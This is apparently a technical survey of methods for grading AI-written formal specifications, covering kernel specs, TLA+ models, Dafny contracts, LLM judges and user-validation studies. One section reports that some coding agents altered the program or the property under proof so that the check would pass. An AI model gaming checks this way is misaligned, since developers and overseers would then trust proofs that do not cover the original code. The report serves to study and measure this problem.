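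For each call, a model writes a Python function that takes the kernel's state before the call and returns the state after it. This is stricter than an ordinary contract because it allows only one next state. The prompt contains a description of the call, its code, the verifier's assumptions and up to five worked examples. Each call appears in five tasks, for a total of 245. The code is correct in 49 tasks and contains one to five planted bugs in the rest.

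The verifier checks the generated specification against several versions of the kernel, some of them faulty. The specification passes if the verifier returns the same result for it as for a reference specification on every version. The list of versions is finite, but each result covers all kernel states. If the list includes the correct kernel, a specification that passes must describe the same behaviour as the reference, under the verifier's assumptions.

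The best model, Doubao-1.5-pro, passed 55.1% of the tasks. It did better when the code was correct (63.3%) than when it had any of the five types of bug (41% to 53%), even though the description was always correct. Without worked examples, none of the five models tested this way passed any tasks. The models are all old now, so current ones would probably score higher.

Stronger models won't necessarily make the method work for other kernels. Hyperkernel's verifier, for example, assumes a single processor, while most modern computers have several. For seL4, another verified kernel, Li and colleagues cite 7 person-months for writing the specification and 11 person-years, about 19 times as much effort, for verifying 10,000 lines of C. Yang and colleagues say the reverse is often true, with a precise specification taking more effort to write than the program takes to verify.

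Unsupported language features limit static grading even for short programs. Misu and colleagues left out 38 of FormalBench's 700 methods because those methods return nothing or use Java's most general type, Object. Methods that return nothing usually exist to change state, which is common in large systems.

### Checking a model against a running system

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) combines execution and static checking to grade specifications of software in which many threads or machines act at once. Each specification models the whole system in TLA+, a language for describing a system's possible states and the steps between them. Cheng and colleagues say experts need months to years to write such a model by hand. The benchmark doesn't need a reference model, but adding a system to it takes about four days, mostly spent making the code record what it does.

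The benchmark covers eleven systems, from a simple lock to ZooKeeper's leader election, which has 5,360 lines of code. The grader checks the syntax and then runs the model in a tool that explores its reachable states. It then compares the model with traces (recordings of the real system's steps) and finally checks invariants, such as the rule that only one thread can hold a lock at a time.

The last two checks are both necessary. Traces record only steps that really happened, so they provide valid cases but no invalid ones. A model that lets a second thread take a lock already in use can still reproduce every recorded step, and only the invariant catches the error. A model in which no thread ever takes the lock satisfies that invariant but cannot reproduce the traces. In the 2025 results for Etcd Raft, the part of a widely used database that keeps its copies in agreement, the best model satisfied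 92% of the invariants but matched only 15% of the recorded actions.

The team later reran the benchmark with newer language models and published the results through SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems researchers. Syntax scores were nearly perfect, but the leading models averaged about 46% on traces and 41% on invariants. Some reproduced a textbook version of the protocol instead of the actual code. In ZooKeeper, for example, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but the specification Claude Sonnet wrote kept both. Specula, an agent the same team built for this task, scored 100% on both checks.

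A full score still depends on what the traces contain. In one run, the system never executed the code for one of the locking actions, so the grader had no recorded steps to compare with that part of the model. The traces also simplify the state. For Raft, they can record only a long log's length and the term number of its last entry, but some actions depend on entries in the middle. The team currently relaxes those checks by hand.

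## What a passing grade justifies trusting

A developer may reason that the contract passed its checks and the program verifies against it, so the program does what the developer wanted. This argument needs four premises, and no single grading method supports all of them.

| Premise | What supports it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The program finishes and satisfies the contract | A proof by the verifier | The proof concerns altered code, rests on an unproved assumption, or ignores overflow or endless loops |
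| The precondition admits every input that the task allows | Test cases with valid inputs, or a proof of P0 ⇒ P | The suite lacks the input that matters, or the reference is wrong |
| For those inputs, the postcondition accepts only outputs that the task allows | Test cases with wrong outputs, or a proof of Q ⇒ Q0 | The suite lacks the output that matters, or the reference is wrong |
| The task description says what the developer wants | The developer's own judgement | The description is ambiguous or leaves something out |

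Together, the premises guarantee that the program returns an allowed output for every input the task allows. The precondition admits each such input, so the proof covers it. The program therefore returns an output that the postcondition accepts, and the task allows every such output. If the description is also right, that output is one the developer wanted.

If a program verifies against a contract whose precondition is too weak or whose postcondition is too strong, it still returns correct outputs for legitimate inputs. A contract with either flaw can therefore fail a benchmark and still justify trusting a program verified against it.

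References vary in quality. Half of CLEVER's had arguable errors, but *AuXSpec* (2026), which also uses Lean, reports a much lower rate. One author compared all 300 of its test problems with their descriptions, without help from a language model, and found errors in 21. A correctness proof exposed one more, for a total of 7.3%. The true rate may be higher, because the author recorded an error only when they had a test case that exposed it. The count also includes mistakes in the reference programs, which don't necessarily affect the contracts. Easy problems had more errors than hard ones (9.7% against 5.5%).

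### From a model's average to one contract

A benchmark score estimates how often a model writes a passing contract for tasks like those in the benchmark. It is only a starting point for assessing a single contract, because pass rates vary with the difficulty of the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 78% of the problems in the benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, but its rate fell from 90% on the easiest problems to 50% on some of the hardest. GPT-5.3-Codex's rate fell from 73% to 27% over the same range.

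Results also vary between attempts at the same problem. Of the 581 problems, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 237 in only one or two of its three runs. For those problems, one passing contract doesn't mean that another attempt will pass. Everyday requests are also usually less precise than contest problems, so the scores may overstate performance on ordinary work.

Better evidence must come from checks on the contract itself. A developer rarely has a reference contract but often has a few ordinary tests. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, a January 2026 study by Faria, Trigo and colleagues of 110 Dafny programs, shows how a verifier can use them. Each program came with tests that call a method and assert something about its result. Dafny verifies these tests using only the method's contract, so the proof fails if the contract is too weak to guarantee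 the expected result.

One program searches a list for a value and returns any position where it occurs, or −1 if it is absent. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that stated what −1 means and what a result of 0 or more means, but didn't rule out results below −1. The program's body passed formal verification against this postcondition, but the postcondition failed the tests because, for the list [3, 2, 1, 3] and the value 2, it allowed −5 as well as the right answer, 1.

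Faria and colleagues inspected 165 of Claude's failed attempts, excluding syntax errors and timeouts. In seven of them, the body verified but the tests exposed a weak or missing postcondition. This proportion doesn't estimate how often contracts are too weak, because the sample contains only failures and the models had access to the tests while writing.

Ordinary tests of this kind can't expose a postcondition that is too strong, because a stronger postcondition only makes the assertions easier to prove. They also can't expose a precondition that is too weak if every test uses a legitimate input. Of the contracts for all 110 programs, 106 were equivalent to expert versions. Of the other four, one had a postcondition that was too strong and three had preconditions that were too weak.

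To catch postconditions that are too strong, Faria and colleagues added assertions that Dafny should fail to prove. For example, 3 occurs at positions 0 and 3 in [3, 2, 1, 3], and the task allows either answer. If Dafny can prove that the result is 0, the postcondition is too strong because it rules out position 3. With feedback from these tests, Claude corrected all four contracts. The method also addresses the gap in the test suites by Wang and colleagues, which caught no overly strong postconditions.

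### When one model writes everything

Tests are useful evidence partly because they come from a different source than the contract. That advantage shrinks when one model writes the code, the contract and the tests.

Suppose a model misreads the search task as accepting any position of k. It writes an ordinary binary search, the "any match" contract, and a test that expects 2 for k = 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. The program verifies against the contract, and both pass the test, although the right answer is 1. More tests based on the same misreading wouldn't expose the error.

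An error in a program can easily spread to its contract. As described earlier, Wang, Chen and colleagues found 111 contracts that verified because they followed the program's faulty behaviour, even though the models also had the task description. The researchers then tried a workflow called RULER, in which the model works out the expected clauses from the description alone before it sees the code and the verifier's messages. Most repair loops stop when verification succeeds, which is the wrong signal if the program has a bug. RULER can also stop after a failed proof, if a language model judges that the contract matches the description.

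Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that such methods don't fully solve the problem. They also found that generated contracts were worse at predicting whether a program met its requirements than HoarePrompt, a method in which a language model describes the program's states in plain language without proving anything.

Using several models helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. On 95 of the 581 problems, all three closed models that Agarwal and colleagues tested failed. Given the models' overall success rates, independent failures would produce only about 27 such problems. Much of the excess may come from problems that are hard for every model or from restrictions in the grader, and models can fail the same problem for different reasons. But they sometimes make the same mistake, as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex did in the task about overlapping rectangles.

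### A language model's opinion

A language model's verdict is easy to obtain. The judge in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment received the problem statement, a few official tests and the contract. It approved 49 of the 191 contracts known to be wrong. Its verdict was still informative, because 36% of all the contracts it judged had a known error, compared with 14% of those it approved. The judge is therefore a useful filter but a poor final check, especially since the same model wrote the contracts and may have repeated its misreadings when judging them.

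Tests can catch some errors that a language-model judge misses. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a system that follows such a judge with property-based testing, which tries a contract on many automatically generated inputs. For 188 problems, seven wrong contracts got past the judge. The tests caught two of them, and the other five passed both checks. Seven contracts are too few to estimate a detection rate.

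### Asking the user

None of these checks can establish that the description matches what the user wants. Lahiri therefore argues for involving users in validation, with as few questions as possible. His main example is TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs that give different results. It then shows the user a possible test and asks whether the result is right.

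For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", TiCoder asks the user whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, the result should not contain repeats, and TiCoder discards the programs that return them. The tests that the user approves can be used again later, including to check a contract.

In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%, and they reported a lower mental load. The study was small and used benchmark problems. It also measured judgements of code rather than contracts, so it supports the approach for contracts only indirectly.

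The main objection is that people misread formal statements too. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description and a model-written postcondition, and judged whether the postcondition was correct. Participants correctly judged about 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

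They approved 74% of the correct postconditions and 51% of the incorrect ones. At these rates, if half the postconditions in a set are correct, an approved one has only a 59% chance of being correct.

Plain-English explanations gave no overall benefit. Participants judged less accurately with poor explanations than with good ones, and were more confident with poor explanations than with none. Methods that translate a contract back into English for the user to confirm, as Zeng and colleagues propose, therefore need a reliable translation.

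In this study, an "incorrect" postcondition is one that rejects some correct output, so it is too strong. For the argument at the start of this section, that is less dangerous than being too weak. Participants also rated how fully each postcondition described the function, which is closer to judging whether it is too weak. Kaufman and colleagues take these ratings as evidence that developers can tell stronger postconditions from weaker ones. But the correlation between the ratings and the share of faulty programs each postcondition caught was only 0.18, which is weak support.

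An earlier experiment found similar difficulties with another kind of formal statement. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a set of rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete a task in a capture-the-flag game. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time. Participants were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve the rules, which made them more accurate on valid sets and less accurate on invalid ones.

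These results conflict with the TiCoder study less than they seem to, because TiCoder users judge single examples. One incorrect postcondition in Kaufman and colleagues' study was for a function that returns the common elements of two lists without repeats. The postcondition compares the result with a list that keeps repeats from the first input, so for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it rejects the right answer, [1]. Spotting this error in the code takes some care, but most people could easily say whether [1] is right for those lists.

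A tool could therefore show users concrete cases and whether the contract accepts each one. Someone still has to choose cases that would reveal a mistake. TiCoder chooses cases on which candidate programs disagree, so it can miss a misreading that all the candidates share.

### When the grade becomes the target

Coding agents often revise their work until it passes a check. Passing is then weaker evidence of a good contract, because the agent may have satisfied the check without writing one. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured one form of this on 630 C programs, where some models changed the program or the property they were supposed to prove. Excluding those outputs lowered measured accuracy by about 20% in relative terms. Some of the changes were harmless rewrites, but a grader should still confirm that the proof concerns the original program and property.

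Even without such changes, optimising for acceptance has limited value. Misu and colleagues used a tool that automatically revises prompts based on the verifier's feedback. It improved weak prompts, but none of its prompts beat the best handwritten one.

A more informative grade makes a better target. Coding agents wrote more adequate contracts when Misu and colleagues showed them their Spec-Harness scores, both for 120 programs from FormalBench and for another 120 from SpecGenBench.

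| Agent | Adequate, verifier only | Adequate, with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52% | 62% |
| Codex | 60% | 75% |
| VeriAct | 57% | 63% |

Across the two benchmarks, the gains ranged from 3 to 16 percentage points, and three of the six were statistically significant. Each agent ran only once per task, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. Codex also wrote better preconditions, although its target covered only the postcondition scores. Tasks took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long when the scores were available.

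The agents never saw the test cases behind the scores, and the final evaluation used different ones, so the agents probably didn't just fit their contracts to particular examples. Both sets of cases could still miss the same errors, because their labels come from the same program.

### Uses for imperfect contracts

A contract can be useful even if it is too unreliable to support a claim that a program is correct. The postconditions that caught about one in eight historical Java bugs are an example. According to Lahiri, the bugs they caught included some that Daikon, an older tool that infers conditions from program runs, had missed. When a postcondition fails, a developer can inspect the case and decide whether the program or the contract is wrong.

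Grades for imperfect contracts can also help select training data. Lahiri describes a project that used test-based scores to filter model-written Verus contracts and proofs before training a model on them. The trained model's proof accuracy was 3.6 times that of GPT-4o prompted without examples. This result measures proof writing and doesn't show that the selected contracts were faithful.

Chen and colleagues used contracts to choose between programs. For each LeetCode problem, a model wrote ten candidate programs, a contract and five test inputs. The researchers discarded any input that the contract's precondition rejected, ran the programs on the remaining inputs, and ranked the programs by how often the postcondition accepted their outputs.

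| Model, with reasoning off | Contracts that pass the benchmark | Random program is correct | Top-ranked program is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.2% | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.1% | 71.2% | 73.9% |

The ranking helped even though most of the contracts failed the benchmark. To help rank programs, a contract only has to accept the outputs of correct programs more often than those of wrong ones. A missing type check, for example, makes a contract fail the benchmark but has no effect on the ranking if all the test inputs have the right type.

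Re-ranking achieved at most about a fifth of the possible improvement. Five programs picked at random included a correct one for 73.3% of the problems with the smaller model and 84.1% with the larger, so a perfect choice among all ten would have solved at least that many. The gains may be small partly because the same model wrote the programs, the contract and the inputs. If a program and the contract contain the same misinterpretation of the problem, that program will rank highly.
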